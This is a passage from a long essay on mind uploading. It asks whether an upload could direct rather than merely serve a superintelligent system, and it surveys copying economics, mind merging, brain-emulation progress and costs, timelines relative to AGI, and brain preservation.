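A person's approval of an upgrade is still useful evidence when the upgrade hasn't changed the faculties she judges with. If engineers enlarged only her memory, she could assess the result by much the same standards as before, and her satisfaction would be good evidence that the upgrade had served her. Her satisfaction with Zen Garden would be poor evidence, because a chip that made her calm about everything would also make her calm about having the chip and about any upgrade the shop offered next. She would do well to change her motives last, and to decide about any such change before it happened.

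Even if nobody edited her motives, greater understanding would change them. If she understood her friends far better, she might value some of them more and others less. People usually welcome such changes because they can explain what they have learned. She could ask whether she could justify her new values to the person she was before the upgrade. She probably could after one upgrade, but after twenty the explanation might be far beyond what her original self could understand.

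An upload could carry out this test literally. She could save a copy of herself before each upgrade, then run it afterwards and ask what it thought of her. The upgrade would not have influenced the copy's judgement, though the copy would be a conscious being with wishes of its own. But the first copy would eventually be like a six-year-old boy asked to approve his adult self's marriage, who notices mainly that the man has lost his childhood interests. Giving that copy a veto would prevent her from growing much beyond what it could appreciate, while overruling it would mean relying on judges whose standards the upgrades had helped to form.

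## What part an upload could play in a superintelligent system

An uploaded woman might survive every upgrade, be glad of each one, and still have no say in what a superintelligent system does. Suppose such a system runs medical research for the whole world. She could have any of four roles in relation to it.

As a beneficiary, an upload takes the medicines a superintelligent system develops. As a worker, she does a job for it, such as checking trial results. She becomes a component if engineers build part of her mind into the system, for example using the part that recognises pain in a face to monitor patients who can't speak. As a director, she helps decide which diseases the system tackles and what risks it takes with patients. Directors participate most fully because their thinking, choices and values all shape what happens, whereas a worker contributes her thinking to aims that others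 have chosen.

| Role | Would the outcome differ without her? | Does she understand what the system does? | Does she endorse it? | Whose point of view is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, but without effect | Hers, outside the system |
| Worker | Within her task | Her own task, at least | She need not | Hers, alongside many others |
| Component | Perhaps greatly | No | No | Perhaps nobody's |
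| Director | Yes, including its aims | The main choices and their results | Yes, and the system changes course if she stops | Hers, alone or with other directors |

A director is someone whose judgement affects what the system does. If she had understood the options and judged differently, the system would have acted differently. Making a difference isn't enough to be a director, and a component can make a bigger difference than a director does. If engineers removed the pain detector, thousands of patients might suffer, but the detector understands nothing and has approved nothing. Approval isn't enough either, since a contented pensioner may approve of everything her company does without influencing any of it.

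This test is too strict for members of large groups. One voter hardly ever changes the result of an election, yet we say that citizens govern themselves. A fairer test is whether the result would have changed if everyone who agreed with the voter had changed their minds. By that test, an upload could be one of a million directors, with as much influence as a citizen has in a democracy.

### More time to think

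Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says uploads might become very powerful because they could run on faster hardware and people could copy them.

An upload who ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* claims that an upload with three years to work on a problem will always beat a human with one day, which is about the same ratio. The extra time would be a huge advantage in most intellectual work, but "always" is too strong, because more time doesn't help someone who is missing a crucial piece of evidence.

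Chalmers thinks speed and numbers might be almost enough for superintelligence, even without ways of thinking much better than ours. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Fitting five years into a second would take a speed-up of about 160 million times. At a thousand times human speed, a team of uploads could do five years of thinking in less than two days, but they would then have to wait for other people to build the factories.

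When a single upload runs faster, it is easy to say who participates, because there is only one point of view, hers. She has time to understand plans that would overwhelm a slower mind, but her speed doesn't give her any authority. If she runs a thousand times faster than a human and needs a human manager's approval, a two-day wait for his decision will feel like about five and a half years to her.

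### A million copies

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in most detail how copying uploads would affect an economy. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that uploads would reproduce quickly and that wages would fall, although total wealth should rise. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why wages would fall. In his hypothetical example, an uploaded lawyer earns $100 an hour and her computer costs $1 an hour to rent, so anyone entitled to copy her can make $99 an hour by starting another copy. Copies multiply until falling pay and rising rents eliminate the profit and each lawyer earns just enough to keep running.

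Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes the society he expects uploading to produce. Uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), spend most of their time working, mostly in virtual reality, for wages close to subsistence. Employers usually copy whole teams together. Most ems are temporary copies that are deleted after finishing a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins of this society and benefit from the ems' work. Someone who uploaded to avoid being left behind might well envy the people who remained human.

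Hanson could be wrong about wages if governments limited copying. Without such limits, they could not guarantee every upload an income. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of uploads could double in days, so a welfare programme that allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. Expanding into space would not solve this problem, because even colonists who spread at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them up.

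Copying also makes it harder to say who participates. Suppose a million copies of one woman check the results of medical trials. If one of them stopped, nobody would notice, but if they all stopped, research might halt. Together they would have enormous bargaining power, like a trade union, but only if they could agree to use it.

Extra copies of an upload don't necessarily add judgement. Kent asks whether a thousand exact repetitions of one life, with the same surroundings and the same random events, are worth a thousand times as much as one. Whatever their value, exact repetitions of a decision provide only one opinion. Copies become useful as advisers once they have read different things and started to disagree, but by then they have also begun to become different people.

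### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, but an employer could save an upload's state when she was working at her best, then start a fresh copy from it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Trainers could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful copies and delete the rest. Because both practices rely on deleting copies, uploads who resisted deletion would be more expensive to employ.

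Some people might not resist being deleted. Someone who accepted Parfit's view of survival could regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening, if another copy carried on from the night before. Others might consider deletion a real death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

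A superorganism could give one person's values extraordinary influence. Its members could test a saved copy's loyalties thoroughly and then run billions of copies as officials, soldiers and police. They would replace each copy after a short period of work, before its opinions had time to change. Shulman says such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. Rival states could admit each other's inspectors, because inspectors who reverted to a saved copy after every visit would remember no secrets.

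The woman who supplied the saved copy would seem to be a director on a vast scale. Every official would understand and endorse the aims, and changing the saved copy would change the whole government. But none of the officials would live long enough to learn much from governing, and the saved copy could be a thousand years out of date and still be in charge. For someone who wanted to grow along with machine intelligence, this would be a strange success, because the world would be governed according to her opinions but those opinions would never develop. She could update the saved copy from time to time, but each update would risk the change of values that the deletions were meant to prevent.

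Hanson doubts that superorganisms would spread so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that loyalty in human organizations is strong in teams and firms and weak in nations. Copies assigned to different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to combine their knowledge in one mind. A single copy that was fairly good at everything would then lose to specialists. He thinks uploads could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights, contracts and trade. An upload could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and live only as long as it could pay for its existence.

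Hanson's objections to Shulman's global superorganism are persuasive, but his contracts have a problem too. Suppose a woman agrees on Monday that a copy of her made on Tuesday will run for an hour and then end. The copy remembers agreeing and may still think the terms were fair. But the woman expected to benefit from the copy's work and go on living, while the copy has to end. If the copy changes its mind after fifty minutes, it's hard to see why the earlier promise should bind it, unless it also accepts that it lives on in the woman. The uploads best suited to an economy that relies on such contracts would therefore be those who cared least about which copy they were.

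### Joining minds

Copies remain separate minds even when they cooperate. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider what would happen if separate minds were wired together. They reason by analogy with the brain, where 200 to 250 million fibres connect the two hemispheres. Cutting those fibres seems to leave two conscious minds, so adding millions of similar connections between two brains might turn two minds into one. If two people's brains were already running on computers, a programmer could connect a neuron in one to a neuron in the other as easily as two neurons in the same brain.

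Two joined minds could notice things that neither would notice alone. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist whose subjects are connected in a way that only someone who knew both in depth could see. The physicist wouldn't know which parts of physics to explain in conversation, but if their minds were joined, the economist could draw on all of the physicist's knowledge. Joining would also help people trust each other, because each could check that the other had the same goal.

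Who participates depends on how the minds are joined:

- In a light connection, Albert and Bob exchange some memories and skills but otherwise think separately. Each is a participant in his own right.
- Albert and Bob could also share a single store of memories while keeping separate streams of conscious thought. There are still two points of view, though each man remembers what the other has done.
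- In a complete merger there is one stream of thought, which belongs to someone Sotala and Valpola call Albob. Albob participates, and it is doubtful whether Albert still does.

Some versions of the psychological view imply that Albob is both Albert and Bob, while others imply that he is a new person. He may well feel like both, since he remembers both lives. Albert's hopes of participating depend more on how much of Albob's thinking comes from Albert than on whether Albob is Albert. If half of Albob's interests and convictions were Albert's, Albert could expect most big decisions to reflect his concerns.

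A merger with a superintelligent system would be much less equal. Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory of attention called biased competition, in which different parts of the brain support rival interpretations of what is going on and the one with the most support wins. If Albert's mind joined one a million times larger through connections like those inside a brain, his interpretations would lose nearly every time. His memories might all survive in the larger mind, but he would have become a component of it. He would have more influence with a lighter connection, because he could still form his own opinions and argue for them.

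Albert could also bargain before merging. Sotala and Valpola suggest that two minds with different aims might agree to merge if the new mind would pursue both sets of aims, and they note that neither could betray the deal afterwards. This works well when the aims are compatible and each mind has something the other wants, but a superintelligent system might want very little from Albert. Even if it agreed to pursue his aims, it would do so without his thoughts or choices.

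Sotala and Valpola consider an extreme case of this separation of aims from people, in which minds trade memories so freely that they might eventually all know the same things and differ only in what they want. It might then make more sense to talk about the fortunes of a preference, such as the wish to protect Finland's economic interests, than about any person who has it. People who care mainly about their causes could be satisfied with that, although no particular person would be taking part.

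Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, asks how connected minds might upset our individualistic ways of thinking about what we owe each other. Merging minds raises a problem of consent. Sotala and Valpola ask whether it would be murder if Bob forced Albert to merge with him and neither man existed separately afterwards. A court would have trouble punishing Bob, because the only person left to imprison would also be the victim.

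### The slow core

An uploaded woman could attach machine modules to her own mind instead of joining another, and leave the important thinking to her human-derived core. This seems the most promising way to become a director of a superintelligent system, but the core may be much slower than the modules.

Suppose a task would take an uploaded person 100 hours on her own. She gives 80 per cent of it to modules that work 100 times faster than she does and keeps 20 per cent, which she cannot do while the modules are working. The modules finish in 48 minutes and she takes 20 hours, so the whole task takes 20.8 hours, making her about 4.8 times faster than she was alone. Even infinitely fast modules would make her only five times faster, while a rival who gave the modules the entire task would finish in an hour.

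Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. If the core does a share *c* of the work at speed *k*, and the modules do the rest at speed *m*, the overall speed-up is 1/(*c*/*k* + (1 − *c*)/*m*). The table shows how the overall speed-up changes in the same invented example.

| Arrangement | Core's time | Modules' time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 hours | 48 minutes | 4.8 |
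| Core runs 10 times faster | 2 hours | 48 minutes | 36 |
| Core and modules both run 10 times faster | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 48 |
| 20 copies of the core divide its work | 1 hour | 48 minutes | 56 |
| Core keeps 1 per cent of the work | 1 hour | 59 minutes | 50 |
| Core keeps 0.1 per cent of the work | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 91 |

An upload can move to faster hardware, which a biological brain can't do, but better hardware will usually speed up the modules too. If both run ten times faster, she still takes 96 per cent of the time, and her rival is ten times faster too. To catch up, she would have to improve faster than the modules, probably by changing how she thinks, which again raises the doubt about whether the enlarged mind would still be her.

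Copies of an upload help only with work they can divide. Twenty copies could read twenty reports in the time the original takes to read one, but weighing the reports against each other would still require a mind that knew what was in all of them.

Her best reply is that she can be in charge without doing 20 per cent of the work. The head of a hospital treats few patients but may decide whether it opens a cancer ward. As Hanson reads him, Shulman thinks that a mind's values would fit in a small file, even if working out how to achieve them took enormous computation. If so, she could set the aims in a few minutes and let the modules do the rest. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias that it is far from obvious that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind.

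Hanson's doubt seems right for most human values. The woman could take a few seconds to tell the medical system to cure malaria. It might then find one treatment that saved more lives but caused some infertility, and another that was safer but would take ten more years. She hasn't told the system which she prefers, and she may not know until she has thought about both. A large project would involve thousands of such choices. She could decide only the most important ones, but she would have to trust the system to identify these and describe them fairly. If she knew only what she read in the system's summaries, whoever designed them could have more influence than she did.

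An uploaded person might let another module predict what she would have chosen. If its predictions were accurate, the decisions would still reflect her values, although she would no longer make them herself. She could keep more control by checking a random sample of the predictions and overruling the ones she disliked. She would then have a real part in running the system, much like an appeal court judge, even if she never saw most of the decisions.

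Competition could take even that away. In a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers", Bostrom imagines uploads who hand over their abilities to specialized modules, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually a module reads their goals and manages their lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and over time their rivals drive them out. The result could be a technologically brilliant society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. An upload who took this path would go from directing the system to being a component of it, and might finally survive only in name.

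Bostrom offers this as a possibility, not a prediction. He allows that modules might need to fit together so closely that a roughly human-like mind would remain the most efficient package, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. If competition did lead to his scenario, he thinks the only remedy might be a world order with a single highest authority able to restrain that competition.

### Who owns the computer

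Unlike a biological person, an upload needs computer hardware to run on, and someone else may own it. If she rents it, the owner can slow her down, pause her or switch her off when she can't pay. At subsistence wages, she would spend all her earnings on staying as she was, with nothing left for growth. A human who owned a large data centre might have far more influence over a superintelligent system than a brilliant upload who rented space there.

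Owners might also want the uploads as property. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. He expects that most people wouldn't regard uploads as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that without moral or legal barriers "slavery will be an available option". He may be too pessimistic about how people would see uploads, because an upload could telephone her sister and talk about their childhood. But a company that owned uploads could prevent such calls.

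Hanson agrees that uploads would need legal protection, and argues that they would need property rights to stop other uploads from stealing from them or enslaving them. Chalmers is less confident that legal contracts would protect anyone from much more powerful minds. He is discussing humans dealing with advanced machines, and mentions what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones, but the point applies equally to an unimproved upload. If she had little to offer the machines and could not punish them, they would keep their promises to her only if they cared about doing so.

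Even good laws would be hard to enforce. Shulman notes that people would have a stronger motive to pirate uploads than to pirate any existing software, because the labour of uploads would be a much larger part of business costs. A pirated upload could be forced to work in secret, with no way to tell anyone. A country that banned abuses might also fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman imagines economies that double in weeks, in which a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one country overwhelming power.

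An upload and other people may disagree about whether the upload should keep running. Feygin and colleagues worry that someone might regret being uploaded but find that ethical rules forbade anyone to switch the upload off. They compare this to the Human Genome Project, whose volunteers could not withdraw their DNA from the public database. The comparison is imperfect because a DNA sequence has no wishes. The person who was scanned shouldn't be able to end a running upload's life because she has changed her mind, but she could reasonably insist that nobody start another copy from her scan.

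The right to edit uploads matters most for participation. An owner who could adjust an uploaded woman's motives could make her endorse anything, so her approval would be no evidence that the system served her. Employers could get much the same result by choosing whom to copy. In his other piece for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. Uploads chosen this way would endorse their work sincerely, but they would still be workers, because if they had wanted something different, employers would have copied someone else.

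### Who goes first

According to Reason, Hanson thinks a few hundred to a thousand people would be enough to supply the minds for this economy. Most would come from among the most productive people alive, and each might have billions or even trillions of copies. With a thousand places and about eight billion people in the world, a randomly chosen person would have about a one in eight million chance of being included.

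A few scanned brains might be enough because, as Kent points out, scanning one brain and copying the result would probably be much cheaper than scanning many, and engineers would only have to make one emulation efficient. In Gizmodo, Hanson gives the example of training one upload to be a good lawyer and making a billion copies. Sotala and Valpola add that if the best worker in a field were a tenth of a per cent better than the next, employers might copy only the best, so even the second-best lawyer in the world could find no work as an upload.

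Researchers who worry about safety would choose differently. Feygin and colleagues want the first upload to be a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is happy, benevolent, averse to conflict and not much interested in power. They would exclude everyone involved in the project and their families, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. Candidates would train for a long time, as astronauts do, partly to give them time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues advise against a popular election and compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". Shulman also recommends selecting and testing early uploads carefully, since later ones might descend from them.

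These are sensible qualities in someone who might become very powerful, but a person with them could be a poor defender of human interests. If she disliked conflict and did not want power, she might give way whenever a machine argued with her, or gladly leave the decisions to it. It would be safer to upload several people with different temperaments and let none of them act alone.

An ordinary person who uploaded later could still take part as a citizen if uploads had votes, but copying makes it hard to decide how many. If every copy had a vote, anyone who could afford a billion copies could win an election. If all the copies of one person shared a vote, two copies who had lived apart for a century and now disagreed would have to settle on one candidate. Giving copies separate votes after they had lived apart for twenty years, for example, would reduce both problems, but an upload running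 a thousand times faster than a human would experience twenty years in about a week.

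## Whether uploading could arrive in time

An upload can help decide what a superintelligent system is for only if she exists before other people or the system itself settles the question. If engineers learn to emulate human brains before they build superintelligence, or at about the same time, the first uploads can grow with it from the start. If emulation comes later, uploads will join on terms others have set. They may have to ask for computing time and permission to copy or improve themselves. Someone who only wants a longer life and a larger mind could accept that. Arriving late would most hurt someone who wanted to help direct the system, because its aims are probably much easier to influence while people can still rebuild it.

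### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing computer models of brains on ten features, and no model did well on all of them. The main shortage is recordings from living brains. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and a million neurons in mice, or roughly 1 per cent. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

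Even a small brain can be hard to emulate. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published their wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) attributes this to the worm's movement. The head of a crawling worm swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

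A large simulation can also seem closer to an upload than it is. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one. The work showed that computers are nearly powerful enough to simulate a brain of this size, but the result was not an upload of the researcher who was scanned.

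### A fruit fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company's stated aim as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulated brain had produced several behaviours in a virtual body for the first time. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows a taste towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

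Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest result than the announcement did. The team joined a published model of the fly's body to a published model of its brain, which has about 140,000 simple neurons wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and moves the body according to the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to it. For instance, one pair of neuron types steers, and another type sets the walking speed. A real fly has more than a thousand such command neurons. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The brain model doesn't learn, and hunger and hormones are largely missing. The visual activity shown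 in the video had little effect on what the virtual fly did.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body that can already walk and groom will make almost any signal look like behaviour. Within two weeks of the announcement, other researchers had demonstrated something similar. They made a model of a worm's nervous system control a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A reviewer's summary of *The digital sphinx* says they trained an extra network to translate between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs until the fly walked. The fly's walking is therefore not evidence that a worm's nervous system can coordinate six legs.

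The sphinx shows that a walking body is no evidence of a good brain model. In Eon's demonstration, the fly's wiring still helped determine when it ate, though not how it moved its legs. When virtual sugar touched the fly, the signal reached the feeding neurons through connections copied from a real brain, and earlier researchers had checked that pathway against living flies. As Carboncopies points out, an upload would also need one particular fly's memories, and nobody has shown that this model contains any.

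### The price of a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated the cost of mapping all of them with electron microscopes. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing mistakes, would cost another $7–21 billion. The project might take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading alone would take about 100,000 person-years.

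Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. One reason is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies and let it swell to twenty times its size. Light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but the swelling moves details that were 10 nanometres apart to about that distance. The method can also identify proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

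The other savings are in proofreading. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. Eighteen proteins allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations, which is too few to give every neuron in a mouse its own code but makes neighbouring neurons much easier to tell apart. Google's program PATHFINDER works on the images. It was trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognise realistic shapes, so it can reject implausible joins between fragments. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

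In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) predicted on E11 Bio's behalf that mapping a mouse brain would be possible within five years at a hundredth of the old cost. Proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the old cost, so eliminating it would make the map about twenty times cheaper. Imaging and software would have to cut the remaining cost another fivefold, which is plausible if light microscopes can do the imaging for a tenth of the price, as Payne expects. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest an even lower cost, nearer $30 million.

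Current prices are far too high for a $100 million map. Schons says that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. Even if PATHFINDER cut that eightyfold, proofreading would still cost nearly $900 million, so the $100 million estimate depends on barcodes or better software removing almost all of that. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. A US government programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A few hundred million dollars and some time in the 2030s seems a safer guess than $100 million and five years, and would still be a large improvement on Wellcome's estimate.

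### What a wiring map leaves out

Emulating a mouse brain would take more than a perfect map of its wiring. Electron microscopy misses most of the brain's chemistry, such as the receptors at each synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues add that many brain signals don't travel along the wiring. Hormones and other chemicals change how whole circuits behave, and nobody knows how much of this an emulation has to include.

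Learning is the most serious gap for anyone who hopes to grow after being uploaded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user djbinder, separates the rules by which neurons respond to signals from the rules by which their connections change. Scientists understand the responses fairly well, because they happen in milliseconds and are easy to record. The changes take hours or days, and the only methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can observe the same synapses before and after a change. Most models therefore keep the connections fixed. An upload with fixed connections might behave normally for a few minutes, but she couldn't form a new memory, let alone become superintelligent.

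Approximate rules for learning might not be good enough either. Antidepressants alter people's emotional reactions, and tranquillisers such as Valium impair memory, although neither quickly rewires the brain. Djbinder infers that an upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years on a drug. To find the right rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. Nobody knows whether the number of measurements needed is closer to a million, which would cost roughly $100 million, or a hundred million, which would cost $5–10 billion.

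### Two sets of forecasts

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people and have nobody's memories, so uploading a particular person would take longer still.

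Most AI forecasts made in 2026 give earlier dates than those for emulation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026), though a company's target for its own product is weak evidence. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Djbinder expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a later median date of 2050 from its experts, assuming AGI arrives this century. It sets a high standard for AGI, which must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. So emulation and AGI would arrive at about the same time only if the slow forecast for AI and the optimistic one for emulation were both right. Superintelligence might come some time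 after AGI, which would give emulation a little longer.

### If emulation came first

Emulation could still arrive first if AI research stalled, or if investors spent as much on emulation as they now spend on AI. Djbinder agrees that hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation forward considerably but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much. Governments could also halt AI development once machines were about as capable as people, and use the pause to finish developing emulation.

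A pause would have to last until emulation is finished. If emulation takes T months and the pause has the same small chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts long enough is about e^(−hT). This is 37 per cent if emulation takes a year and the pause's expected length is also a year. Research done beforehand would shorten T, but djbinder estimates that $100 million spent now would save only about a third of a month, because AI would soon redo most of the work better. In this example, the saving would raise the chance of finishing in time by about one percentage point.

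If a pause did hold, the first uploads would be in the strongest position uploads could hope for. They would be at least as capable as the people negotiating with them, and no superintelligence would yet exist to outvote them. But the first few would probably be volunteers chosen by a government, so most people who wanted to upload would still be waiting.

### If AI came first

Most likely, people will build advanced AI first, and the AI will then help to build emulations. Software could take over the proofreading and design the experiments, but someone would still have to grow cells and slice brains. Djbinder allows three to twelve months to work out how neurons change, two to four to test the method on mice, and two to four to scan a human being. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, so together they would take seven to twenty months if nothing goes wrong. A cautious team would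 also test the method on monkeys. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand laboratory workers.

A superintelligence might find a quicker way to scan a brain. Djbinder, who admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives, doubts it because the scanner has to extract petabytes of information from more than a litre of tissue at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. These physical limits make it even harder to read a living brain without damaging it, so anyone who accepts only gradual replacement should expect to wait longest.

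A year's delay would hardly matter if AI improved slowly. If it improved as fast as Good imagined, uploads would arrive after machines had far surpassed humans. Uploads would also be expensive. Djbinder estimates that one upload would occupy about 20,000 of the processors used for AI in 2026 and cost $40,000 an hour to run. Even at five times human speed, an hour of the upload's work would cost forty times as much as an hour of work from the same biological person.

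An uploaded person probably couldn't run much faster than a human brain at first. The computer has to update every neuron once for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors must finish one update before any can start the next. At a thousand times human speed, each update would have to take a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than a signal takes to travel from one machine to another and back. The thousandfold speed-ups that Moravec and Hanson predict would therefore need a different kind of computer. Engineers could save money by training a smaller network to imitate the upload, but that network would only simulate the person, so Chalmers's argument that a functional duplicate would be conscious wouldn't apply to it.

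So if AI comes first, nobody will need uploads for their labour. They will exist because somebody wants them to, perhaps a rich person who pays for it or a superintelligence that cares about human wishes. A generous superintelligence could give them faster hardware and teach them whatever they had missed. They could then grow as much as they liked, but their place would depend on a decision they had no part in.

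### If brain research sped up AI

Work on emulation might also help AI to arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a complete human emulation would be very useful for controlling AI, but argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad. Engineers could copy one of the brain's methods to improve AI long before anyone could upload a person. Payne's roadmap lends this worry some support, since it lists blueprints for brain-inspired AI among the benefits of a map of the mouse brain.

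One commenter on the LessWrong post mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping whole brains, considering it good for safety. Djbinder thinks the danger is tiny because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. By that estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The estimate is rough, and a single important discovery about how brains learn could make it far too low. But any laboratory that studies learning could make such a discovery, even if no one there was interested in uploading.

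### Waiting as a preserved brain

Someone who is sixty in 2026 will probably not live until the 2070s, but her brain might last until then if technicians preserved it when she died. They could cool it to a very low temperature, using chemicals to limit ice formation, or fix its proteins in place with aldehydes. Both methods are meant to preserve the brain until it can be scanned and copied, or repaired with technology that nobody has invented yet. Practitioners think uploading is more likely to come first. Preservation organisations report several hundred patients so far.

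No one has revived a preserved person, so the evidence is mainly expert opinion. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American doctors about a hypothetical patient whom technicians preserve within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and whose brain is found intact down to its synapses and important molecules. The doctors estimated how likely it was that the brain still held much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. Their median estimate was 25.5 per cent. In an earlier survey of neuroscientists, the median estimate for preservation under ideal conditions was 40 per cent.

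The doctors were judging only whether an excellent preservation would keep enough information, not anyone's chance of waking up. They were less favourable about eventual revival, which 47 per cent called implausible and 28 per cent called plausible. Few doctors are experts on how brains store memories, and Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* points out that all three researchers work in cryonics. Still, the survey suggests that many doctors with no stake in the matter don't regard preservation as absurd.

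Real patients are seldom preserved under ideal conditions. Clots form soon after the heart stops and make it hard to pump preservatives through the brain, but the law does not let technicians start until a doctor has declared death. Of the doctors surveyed, 71 per cent would allow a dying patient to take a drug that prevents clots. Only 44 per cent would let technicians start on an unconscious patient whose heart was still beating, even if she had chosen an assisted death and asked to be preserved, and 29 per cent were against.

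After that, she depends entirely on other people. According to *How likely is brain preservation to work*, civilization has to survive, someone has to develop the technology, and those who have it must be allowed to revive her and willing to pay for it. These conditions are connected. A society rich enough to emulate brains, for example, is also more likely to be able to afford to emulate hers. Simply multiplying the chances together would therefore be a mistake. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance, both happen a quarter of the time when they are independent, but half the time when they always occur together.

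The hardest thing to predict is whether anyone will be willing to revive a preserved person. She can't work, vote or complain. She may have left money for her revival, but somebody has to look after it for decades and then spend it as she wished. If a superintelligence is in charge by then, her revival may depend on whether it, or the people it listens to, think they owe anything to the dead. Preservation could give her a long future, but she would have even less influence over the terms of that future than an upload who arrived late.

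### Rebuilding people from records

Some people will leave no brain to scan and could only be reconstructed from records. Waiting might give them a more intelligent builder but wouldn't add to the evidence. Djbinder estimates that the wiring of a human brain amounts to about 1.7 × 10^16 bits, at least 85 times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for recording a whole lifetime.

A builder might start with the generic human emulation that Schons expects and adjust it until it reproduced the dead woman's letters and jokes. But many different brains could produce the same letters and jokes, so records would be more useful as a supplement to a damaged brain. If a scan left it unclear whether she had learned Polish or Czech, an old postcard could provide the answer.

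## Whether uploading is a reasonable choice under uncertainty

The first clinic to offer uploading would probably open before philosophers had agreed on whether its customers survived. A surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died during an operation, but even a clinic that had produced a thousand contented uploads couldn't tell a customer whether the original people had survived. She would have to choose without knowing whether she would survive.

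### Searle's wager

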